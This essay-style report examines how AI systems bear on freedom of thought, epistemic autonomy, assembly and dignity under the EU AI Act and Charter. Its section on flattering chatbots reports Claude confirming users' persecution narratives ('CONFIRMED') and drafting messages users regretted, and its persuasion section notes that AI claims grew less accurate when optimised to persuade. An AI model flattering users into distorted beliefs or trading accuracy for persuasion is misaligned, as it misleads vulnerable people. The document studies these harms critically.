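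The manipulation ban has the most demanding conditions. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes one of the Commission's examples, a video with images that flash by too quickly for viewers to notice but can still influence them. Even that technique is banned only if it also distorts behaviour and is likely to do significant harm. The ban therefore depends on severity and likelihood, the same criteria that suit an absolute right so badly on an assessment form. It also depends on what people do. A chatbot that gradually changed a user's political outlook, as some persuasion experiments suggest is possible, might escape the ban if the user did nothing different or suffered no significant harm.

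The emotion recognition ban requires no proof of harm. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers recruitment and probation, and systems that use faces, voices or typing patterns. The call centre therefore may not use its software on staff unless it has a medical or safety reason. But the ban covers only workplaces and education, so it would not stop the centre from analysing its customers' voices. It also applies only to inferences from biometric data, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025). The ban would not cover software that looked for resentment in the wording of employees' emails.

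The ban on biometric categorisation has the same limit for political views. It forbids companies to infer them from people's faces but does not cover inferences from browsing records, which may well be more accurate.

Nobody yet knows how well the bans work. They took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision "highly fragmented". Most of the member states that the Commission consulted in May 2025, three months after the bans took effect, saw no need to change the list. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the states also said they had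 too little experience to judge. The bans the EU has added since then concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

### What is left for an assessment

The benefits office's software reads text, so the Act's bans on biometric systems don't apply. The ban on predicting crime doesn't apply either, because not wanting to work isn't a crime. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, which might cover the software if it drew on data from an unrelated part of claimants' lives or if the cuts were disproportionate to their behaviour. Otherwise, the office may be free to use it. From December 2027, it would normally need a FRIA, which would be the place to ask whether the office is penalising people for what they do or for what it thinks they want.

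The exceptions also need checking. A city bus company might have a valid safety reason to monitor its drivers for signs of anger. Its assessor should ask who sees the readings, how long the company keeps them and whether a manager could use them to decide on promotions, which the safety reason would not cover.

In other cases, nobody is specifically responsible for considering freedom of thought. Article 27 doesn't apply to the political consultancy, which would probably need only a DPIA. The DPIA form has no question about freedom of thought, so the consultancy would have to think of it unprompted.

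## Epistemic autonomy

No article of the EU Charter names epistemic autonomy, the capacity to reason for oneself and choose one's own sources, so an assessor who works through the Charter right by right may never consider it. This capacity overlaps with freedom of thought, because manipulation usually damages both. But people can lose epistemic autonomy even when nobody has exposed, punished or manipulated their thoughts. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about everything and likes its answers might slowly stop checking them.

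### Thinking for oneself and relying on others

Some philosophers equate epistemic autonomy with self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's description of someone who "takes no one else's word for anything" in *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*. Fricker thought anyone who tried to live that way would be paranoid, incapable or irrational. Defining autonomy as self-reliance is also useless for an impact assessment, because relying on any doctor or train timetable would then count as a harm.

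Other accounts leave room for trust. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson describes two characters who think badly. The Maverick insists on working everything out alone and so knows very little. The Codependent hands nearly every question to someone else, including the question of whom to ask. For Matheson, an autonomous person judges well when to rely on their own thinking and when to rely on other people's, and acts on that judgement because they care about the truth.

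Matheson is describing a virtue, and an organisation can hardly grade its users' characters. It can ask whether its system makes it harder for them to think well. The philosopher Tanesini offers a more usable starting point, which treats autonomy as the proper exercise of an ability to form, revise and sustain beliefs in light of one's own reasons. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit. The tenant's epistemic autonomy has three parts:

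- Access to varied sources. The tenant can compare the chatbot's answer with the law itself, a tenants' association or a friend who has been through it. Kawall (2024), in *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, adds that autonomous people also choose their own topics and methods.
- The ability to weigh reasons. The tenant can follow the argument that a landlord must show evidence of damage, and can see that it won't help much if there is a hole in the wall.
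- Control over when to defer. The tenant can trust the chatbot on a small question, pay a lawyer for a large one, and trust the chatbot less after it makes a mistake.

Matheson points out that people can't simply decide what to believe, but they do control how they inquire, much as a job applicant controls the application but not the result. This distinction helps assessors because it is easier to observe whether users open a second source than whether their beliefs are really their own.

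### Why accurate answers are not enough

A person can be misinformed without losing epistemic autonomy, as when a tenant carefully compares three reputable guides that are all out of date.

The reverse can also happen. Matheson and Lougheed discuss epistemic paternalism, in which one person controls what evidence another sees in order to lead them to the truth. Their example is a juror who never sees some evidence because the judge considers it prejudicial. The juror may be more likely to reach the right verdict, but is less free to weigh the case. Courts have public rules about this, and lawyers for both sides can argue over them. If a chatbot left out true facts because they might lead the tenant to a wrong conclusion, the tenant would have no such protection and probably wouldn't know they had been left out.

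A provider could therefore test its chatbot for accuracy, get a perfect score, and still not know whether users can think for themselves.

### A chatbot that is right and always obeyed

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a tension between autonomy and the love of truth, because the best way to get an answer is typically to ask someone who knows more. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about tenancy law correctly, and a tenant alone would get 80% right. If the tenant overrules the chatbot whenever the two disagree, the tenant will still get only 80% right, so always deferring to the chatbot looks sensible.

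Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view AI preemptionism. On this view, the output of a reliable system should replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects it, partly because an AI system may not have considered everything the user knows, and partly because it rarely shows hesitation or other signs that it is out of its depth. Lange would have users treat the output as one reason among others. They should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

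- the question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

When none of these applies, Lange's user defers, so the two views give the same advice in most ordinary cases, but Lange's user has to keep watching for exceptions. A tenant who always obeys the chatbot is still autonomous if they would notice it starting to cite another country's law, but not if they would obey even then, even if every answer so far has been correct.

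People already defer to calculators without much harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) explains that chatbots are different because they may be more reliable on some queries than on others, and because their human-sounding language seems to encourage people to rely on the text instead of checking the facts.

Some experiments test control over deference fairly directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The trial measures whether people stop deferring when they should, though only for one kind of task.

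Studies of skill loss are less direct. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A comparison over time can't by itself rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. They also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Participants rated themselves, and people who already dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

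Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The clinicians' loss is more serious because they need the skill to check the AI. But the study measured how well they worked without AI, and a closer test of autonomy would measure how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

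### A chatbot that flatters

A flattering chatbot may undermine a person's epistemic autonomy without changing their beliefs. Suppose a tenant suspects that their landlord and neighbours are plotting to drive them out, and the chatbot agrees at every step. The tenant chose the topic and did most of the reasoning. But people need to encounter reasons against a belief to revise it, and the chatbot offers none while appearing to give a second opinion. This would be a problem even if the plot were real, because the chatbot would have agreed either way.

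Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on this from real conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

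About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The most common mechanism was agreeing with what the user already thought, and outright invention was rare. In some conversations, Claude answered elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

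Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer still, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The action cases included people who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are higher, since few people come back to tell a chatbot they regret its advice.

These are rough estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure would count "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

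The study mostly measured a stand-in for autonomy. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by its outcomes, such as inaccurate beliefs, and say that it does not concern capacities. Their rating for beliefs puts fabricated information in the same top category as confirming a delusion, which mixes misinformation with flattery. The rating for value judgements is closer to autonomy, because it measures whether users hand over moral decisions altogether. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a user who asked Claude for a verdict on their marriage also asked two friends the next day.

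### A million people with the same good answer

Suppose a million tenants ask about their deposits and all receive the same correct answer, with good reasons and a link to the law. Each is better informed and can still check the answer, so none has lost any epistemic autonomy as defined here.

The group may still lose something. Dellsén argues in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that the benefit of thinking for oneself is sometimes collective, and rejects the idea that people should do it because it benefits them personally. Matheson gives the example of several doctors who reach the same diagnosis. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the diagnosis if they reached it independently than if they worked it out together.

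Individuals' judgments can improve while the group's gets worse. Suppose five doctors each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a scan shows a tumour, and their mistakes are independent. The majority verdict will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead repeat the verdict of a program that is right 90% of the time, every doctor has improved, but the majority verdict is now right only 90% of the time. The hospital also loses a useful warning, because the doctors no longer disagree about difficult scans.

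The same applies to the million tenants. They lose little while the chatbot's answer is correct, but if the law changes and the chatbot keeps giving the old answer, fewer of them will have heard anything different. On questions with no single right answer, such as what a town should do with an empty market hall, a million copies of one good idea could crowd out others.

One experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests how this narrowing could occur. People who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views. If many people use the same model, such shifts would tend to bring their opinions closer together. This is an inference, because the experiment measured how individuals' opinions changed. A direct test would compare how varied a group's ideas are with and without a shared assistant.

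Even that would be only a proxy for autonomy, because people's views can also converge when they all understand a good argument, as when a class learns a proof.

### What persuasion experiments measure

The largest controlled experiments on AI and belief are about persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, most of which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less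 accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world debating champions, in 18,978 conversations. The elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

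The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

Both sets of experiments measured changes of opinion, which are a poor measure of lost autonomy. Someone persuaded by a good argument has exercised their autonomy, but the 100-point scale would record the same change if they had been tricked. The AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't cover lawful persuasion, so an assessor would have to look at how the change came about.

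In earlier experiments, conversations with AI had reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations, an unusually large effect for this kind of research. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults that changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why. The effect persisted when the AI aimed to inform instead of persuade, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. It became much weaker only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. So the participants seem to have responded to reasons, as an autonomous person does.

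The 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are less reassuring. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. This correlation comes closer to measuring autonomy than a change of opinion does, because it tests whether people can weigh what they hear. But few people could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, whoever made them.

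It is also unclear why more claims persuade more people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but the data don't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with careful reasoning, while the third is a shortcut that anyone can exploit with a machine that generates claims fast enough.

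A warning might help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection in experiments where randomly chosen participants saw a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. By contrast, Costello and colleagues found that telling people about the AI's persuasive aim did not noticeably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Perhaps warned people resist political pressure but still accept good evidence. To find out, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments, because a warning that made people reject true and false claims alike would not make them more autonomous.

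### Why the harm is hard to record

Assessors often learn about harm from complaints, and few people complain about a chatbot they like. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who had acted against their own values gave a lower share than average, often because they already regretted what they had done. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would count many of the worrying conversations as successes.

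People can be satisfied even when their autonomy has been undermined. Matheson borrows an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana about Harriet, a housewife who is content to be subservient because the people around her have taught her that she is inferior to her husband. She endorses her beliefs, but the way she acquired them undermines her autonomy. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer, and an assessor who dismisses what contented users say about their own lives is being paternalistic too.

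The change may also be too slow to notice. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about single conversations but less informative about people who talk to a chatbot every day, and Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research on sustained use. A two-point shift is also undetectable in one person, whose answer could easily vary by that much from week to week. Incident databases may miss such a change because they record events, and it may never produce one.

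Even a large change is hard to detect without a record of what people could do before. Researchers found the clinicians' loss of skill because they could compare the clinicians' detection of tumours over time. A company that gives its staff a chatbot rarely knows how often they checked their sources in the previous year, and it cannot find out later.

When a loss of epistemic autonomy exists only across a population, an assessor can interview every user and find nothing wrong. In the FRIA, assessors must also identify the categories of people a system is likely to affect, and a slight effect on everyone does not fit easily into such categories.

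Researchers also don't agree on what to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no consensus definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI. This may affect which risks experts consider serious. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. False information was among the five most severe, but overreliance was not. The severity scale used numbers of deaths and dollars for some harms and verbal descriptions for intangible ones, and the researchers warn that experts may have focused on harms that were easier to quantify. Overreliance may be less severe, or it may have been harder to rate.

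### Is this just ordinary influence?

Books and teachers also change what people believe, often gradually and with their consent. Children accept most of what adults tell them, and persuasive novels are published without impact assessments. Matheson stresses that people learn to think for themselves only with help from others. A chatbot that patiently explains tenancy law at any hour may do more for a tenant's autonomy than a leaflet would. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI persuasion has to be compared with that advocacy rather than with an ideal debate.

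This objection is right that influence is not in itself a harm, and an assessment that recorded every change of mind as one would be useless. But there are three replies, some better than others.

AI works on a larger scale than a teacher does. A teacher has perhaps thirty pupils, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week. Television also reaches millions, but it can't answer each viewer's objections. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. However, people who aren't being paid to take part in a study may not sit through a long political conversation.

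Another reply, that AI can tailor its arguments to each person, has weaker evidence behind it than many people assume. When the researchers gave the models information about participants, such as their existing attitudes or their age and party, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points on average. That figure measures only the effect of the added information, because the models could already respond to whatever participants said. It is therefore stronger evidence against the fear that AI will use secret profiles to persuade people than against the concern that it can answer any objection.

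The most convincing reply is that so many people depend on so few suppliers. A reader who distrusts one book can pick up another by someone with different views. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes how search engines show users a list of competing sources, while chatbots merge the sources into one answer. If most people get that answer from a handful of companies, a mistake or slant in one model reaches a large share of the public. Asking a friend is also less likely to reveal it if the friend uses the same chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access.

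For similar reasons, many countries regulate who may own broadcasters and how they cover politics. Those rules apply to a whole market, whereas Article 27 requires each deployer to assess its own use. If a thousand schools assessed the same AI tutor, each could correctly find that its own pupils still read books and argue with their teachers, but no assessment would record that the pupils at all these schools now take their questions to the same company.

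## Freedom of assembly and association

Freedom of assembly is the right to gather peacefully with others, for example at a march, a picket or a public meeting. Freedom of association is the right to form, join or stay out of a group, such as a party, a campaign or a trade union. Article 12 of the EU Charter and Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect both. Some official tables of rights leave out Article 12 of the Charter.

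The rights to assembly and association, unlike freedom of thought, are not absolute. A state may restrict them under much the same conditions as it may restrict worship or other ways of showing a belief. An assessor can therefore legitimately weigh the benefits of a police camera against its effect on a march. But that effect is hard to determine, because it is mostly that people stay away.

### How AI can affect these rights

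AI can interfere with gathering and organising in at least five ways:

- Identifying people at protests. Police compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist, or match a photograph afterwards. A 2020 UN report, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), points out that a crowd used to give people some protection against being singled out. Facial recognition can identify many or all of them automatically.
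- Mapping who associates with whom. Software can link people who appear in the same photographs or whose phones are often in the same place. Someone who never joined a group can end up on a list of its supporters.
- Predicting unrest. Software estimates from online posts how large a protest will be and who will lead it, so the authorities can intervene before it starts.
- Hiding calls to gather. Gaumond and Régis mention the Chinese government's use of AI to censor speech about anti-lockdown protests. A platform could have a milder effect without intending it. If its ranking software shows an invitation to few people, the organiser sees a small crowd and can't tell whether anyone else would have been interested.
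- Monitoring union activity. Business Insider reported in 2020 that the US supermarket chain Whole Foods scored its stores for their risk of unionising, using measures such as staff turnover and distance from the nearest union. A tool like that may be too simple to count as AI, but AI can add what staff write to each other.

### How people come to stay away

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched or penalised. Suppose a hospital porter is thinking of joining a march about pay:

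1. The porter hears, or simply assumes, that the police will use facial recognition.
2. The porter believes that the cameras could identify anyone there. This may be wrong, but the belief is enough.
3. The porter imagines a consequence, such as the hospital finding out.
4. The porter weighs that risk against the value of going, knowing that one more marcher will make little difference.
5. The porter stays at home and tells friends it looked like rain.

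Even a remote risk can be decisive at the fourth step. If the porter values going to the march at £20 but sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a £25,000 salary for it, the expected loss of £25 outweighs the benefit. Staying at home is then reasonable, even though the hospital would almost certainly never have known that the porter went.

The cameras can reduce turnout at the march by many more people than they deter directly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described an extreme case in 1978. In a crowd of 100, one person will protest alone, another will join if one person is already there, another if two are, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if the person who needed to see only one other stays at home, nobody else joins, and one person protests alone. Few real crowds depend so heavily on one person. If 30 people would have come regardless,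 losing one of them might change nothing.

Neither case produces an incident to report. The porter may not think of staying away on Saturday as a harm, and the people who stayed away because the crowd looked small don't know that cameras were part of the reason.

### Two court cases on facial recognition

South Wales Police scanned faces in Cardiff while Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was nearby, first in a shopping street in December 2017 and then at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) records that his claim originally covered assembly and expression as well as privacy, data protection and equality, but that he did not pursue the ground on assembly and expression.

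Bridges won on three of his five grounds of appeal, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) explains. The police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, so the interference with privacy had no adequate legal basis. For the same reason, their data protection impact assessment was deficient. They had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

Bridges's lawyers complained that the impact assessment did not address the risks to assembly and expression. The judges replied that this was outside the ground of appeal, which alleged two errors about privacy and personal data. They found fault with the assessment but did not decide whether leaving out assembly mattered.

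Another part of the judgment could make harm to assembly harder to argue. Bridges's lawyers wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, and the police may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments. The Court of Appeal refused, saying that proportionality was not "a question of simple multiplication" and that a negligible effect on one person doesn't gain weight when others experience it too. The judges were discussing privacy, and they didn't need the point to decide the case. The same reasoning would fit assembly poorly, because the strength of a march depends on how many people come. If each of 1,000 people becomes 10% less likely to attend, the march loses about 100 people, even though the effect on each person is small.

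The Russian case began in August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities in advance. He couldn't prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had used it, partly because nobody offered another explanation for how they found him so quickly.

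Glukhin complained of breaches of his rights to freedom of expression and assembly. He had protested alone, which is unusual for an assembly claim. The judges considered the complaint under expression, drawing on principles from assembly cases, and found violations of his rights to expression and privacy. They dealt with the facial recognition itself under privacy. On assembly, they said that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", but they did not estimate how large it might be.

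The judgment quotes evidence of why Russians might be afraid to protest. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained protesters after the event. It reported that the practice became widespread from 2020, with police taking people from workplaces and university classes. This evidence shows that the threat was real, but not how many people stayed at home because of it.

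### London and Vienna in 2026

Freedom of assembly remained part of a legal challenge to the London police's use of live facial recognition this year, but it made no difference to the result. One claimant, Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had avoided protests and public events where the police used the technology, according to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026). The other, Shaun Thompson, was stopped after the software mistook him for his brother.

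In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the claimants argued that the police policy left officers too much discretion. Both sides agreed that the privacy and assembly claims raised the same legal question, so the High Court answered it once. It dismissed the case in April. The claimants had not argued that the cameras were disproportionate, so the judges never had to weigh the people deterred against the suspects caught. Page reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

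The London policy treats assembly more seriously than the Welsh impact assessment did. Officers who authorise a deployment must consider whether it would deter people from a lawful assembly, even if a march is only passing through a crime hotspot. They must refuse permission if a less intrusive method would work. However, the guidance that the High Court of Justice quotes doesn't explain how to estimate how many people would stay away.

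Carlo's evidence could not have filled that gap. According to the High Court of Justice's official summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges excluded or gave no weight to large parts of her statements because much of what she wrote was opinion. Carlo is also a professional campaigner, so her decisions would be a poor guide to those of a hospital porter.

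More accurate software would not solve the problem, because a protester who fears being recognised has more to fear from a system that works well. The London system produced only 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match. An assessor looking for bias and privacy problems would find much to approve of.

In March 2023, police in Vienna photographed a man at a climate protest and later compared his face with a database of more than 600,000 others. They opened a criminal investigation, which the authorities later dropped. The man found out about the comparison only when he asked for his data, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that represented him. Austria's data protection authority ruled that the police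 had acted unlawfully, and Kurier's *Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo war rechtswidrig* (2026) reported the decision in July.

The grounds that epicenter.works describes all concern data protection. The police had relied on a provision written for fingerprint records, which didn't mention facial recognition and lacked the necessary safeguards. His representatives had good reason to argue the case this way, since data protection law gave him a way to find out what had happened and an authority to complain to. Someone who stayed away from the same protest would have no file to request.

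### Campus monitoring

Social Sentinel, a US company that Navigate360 bought in 2020, sold software that scanned social media for signs that students might harm themselves or others. The Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), an investigation by The Dallas Morning News and the journalism school at UC Berkeley, reported that at least 37 colleges had used the software since 2015, and that some had also used it to monitor protesters. Campus police at Kennesaw State University in Georgia used it to monitor at least three protests or political events, and entered details of demonstrators and groups into it before a senator's town hall meeting in 2017.

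The company's representatives promoted the service for "forestalling" protests. According to one of its documents, alerts could give insight into a crowd's leaders and its potential for growth. Navigate360 called the investigation inaccurate and outdated, and its chief executive said the service could not monitor protests. Many of the emails predate the takeover, so the software may have changed. But the police chief of a Texas college still using the service told the reporters that "protests" was one of the buzzwords.

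An assessor who looked only at the software's advertised purpose, preventing suicides and shootings, could easily have missed that it might be used to monitor protests. But an employee of the company had thought of this by 2015, and sent the University of North Texas a suggested rule against monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety. None of the colleges that answered the reporters had rules specifically for the software.

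The investigation didn't establish that any student had stayed away from a protest. A 19-year-old activist named in a Kennesaw State police briefing had no idea that the police were watching, so the monitoring cannot have deterred her at the time. Secret monitoring can still harm assembly, because a college that knows who is organising a protest can obstruct it. Monitoring deters people only once they know about it or suspect it, so the newspaper stories may have deterred some students. The stories may also have helped to end the monitoring, since 1619 Education (2022) reported that many college clients seemed to have cancelled.

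In London, by contrast, the police normally have to announce deployments in advance and put up signs. This lets people object, but it also means the porter learns about the cameras.

### Counting people who are not there

Surveys tend to produce the largest estimates of deterrence. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, reported that 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 would stay away from events where the police used facial recognition. In another survey, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, 62% of 1,212 American internet users said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. Both questions were hypothetical. People can say they would stay at home without having to do so, and some may say it to express disapproval.

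Natural experiments measure what people do after a sudden change in what they know. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the US government's internet surveillance. Penney examined 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that their combined views fell by roughly 27% within two months, from about 3.0 million a month to 2.2 million. Monthly views were still below 2.5 million more than a year later. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

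The difference between 62% and 27% suggests that people overstate how much surveillance deters them, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one counts people and the other counts page views. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Surveys can understate deterrence too, since people who are afraid of being identified may not want to tell a stranger so, and people who gave up on politics years ago may no longer notice the cameras.

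Reading an encyclopedia is also very different from joining a march. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, comes closer to measuring assembly. It compares Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. This is good evidence that facial recognition can suppress protest, though it doesn't show whether people were afraid to come or the police stopped the organisers first. Protesters in China also risk much harsher treatment than protesters in Cardiff.

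Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and finding it harder to trust and organise with others. Such accounts can help explain why surveillance might keep people from gathering in public, and they make that effect more credible, but they can't show how common these experiences are.

### Are the effects small or short-lived?

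Sceptics can point to evidence that people soon return to their old habits. The computer scientist Sören Preibusch tracked web users after Snowden's disclosures and concluded in 2015 that their behaviour had hardly changed, despite continuing media coverage, though he was mainly studying interest in privacy, not willingness to protest. Wikipedia readership also partly recovered. Large marches still take place in cities full of cameras, and heavy-handed surveillance sometimes gives people another reason to protest.

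Courts have also been sceptical of claims based only on deterrence. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a challenge to the army's surveillance of political activity could not proceed, because the claimants had shown no specific harm beyond feeling deterred. In 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's top lawyer proposed a different approach under US labour law. Workplace monitoring would be presumed unlawful if it would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising, without proof that it had actually deterred anyone. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

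An assessor shouldn't take the 38% from the London survey as a forecast, and the sceptics are right about that. But a small or brief effect can still matter, because marches and union ballots happen on particular dates. A union that would have won a ballot by 102 votes to 98 loses if fear keeps five of its supporters from voting, even if they stop worrying a month later. An average can also hide large effects on people with more to lose, such as migrants waiting for a visa.

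The lack of clear evidence from European streets is also only weak evidence that cameras don't deter people from marching. Suppose that cameras keep 5% of people away, and that turnout at otherwise similar marches has a standard deviation of 30% of the average. By a common rule of thumb, a study with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about 16 × (30 ÷ 5)² = 576 marches with cameras and 576 without. No police force is likely to have data on that many comparable marches, so a force could deter 5% of marchers for years without anyone detecting it from turnout.

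## Dignity

A dignity harm is treatment that denies a person's standing as a person, whether or not others are treated better. Dignity is the first right in the EU Charter, so a deployer who works through the Charter will reach it before privacy or non-discrimination. Some lists of AI harms also include it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), for example, has "dignity loss" among its 69 kinds of harm. But the Charter doesn't define dignity, and philosophers disagree about what it means and whether the word is necessary.

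### What dignity means

Until about 1830, "dignity" mostly meant high rank, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*. It now usually means a worth or status that all people share without earning it. Philosophers explain this worth or status in different ways, and each explanation leads an assessor to look for different harms.

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must treat people always as an end and never merely as a means. A warehouse doesn't wrong its workers just by using them to move boxes. It wrongs them if it treats them merely as a means, for instance by letting software set a pace that ignores injury and exhaustion. *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management* calls this instrumentalisation and distinguishes it from dehumanisation, the denial of a person's human attributes.

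Dignity can also mean equal social standing. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies gave everyone the high rank that nobles once held. Stephen Darwall, drawing on the seventeenth-century lawyer Samuel Pufendorf, connects dignity with the standing to make claims on other people and hold them to account. This matters for automated decisions because nobody can hold a computer to account.

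A third account starts from humiliation, which the philosopher Avishai Margalit defines as anything that gives people a sound reason to think their self-respect has suffered. Whether the reason is sound doesn't depend on how the person feels. Staff who mock a care-home resident with dementia humiliate her even if she laughs along. A vain manager who feels humiliated by fair criticism has no sound reason to.

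### Article 1 and the courts

Article 1 of the Charter says that human dignity is inviolable and must be respected and protected. The official explanations describe dignity as a right in itself and the basis of the other rights.

The wording resembles the opening of Germany's 1949 constitution, and German judges have done much to define what it means. They often ask whether the state has treated a person as a mere object, which is close to Kant's idea. In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court said that the state may not register and catalogue someone's whole personality, although it allowed the household survey at issue. In 2006 it overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The state would have used the deaths of innocent passengers as a means of saving people on the ground, and the judges refused to weigh one group of lives against the other.

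Dignity therefore causes the same difficulty on a risk form as freedom of thought, because no saving can justify a violation.

### If everyone got the same treatment

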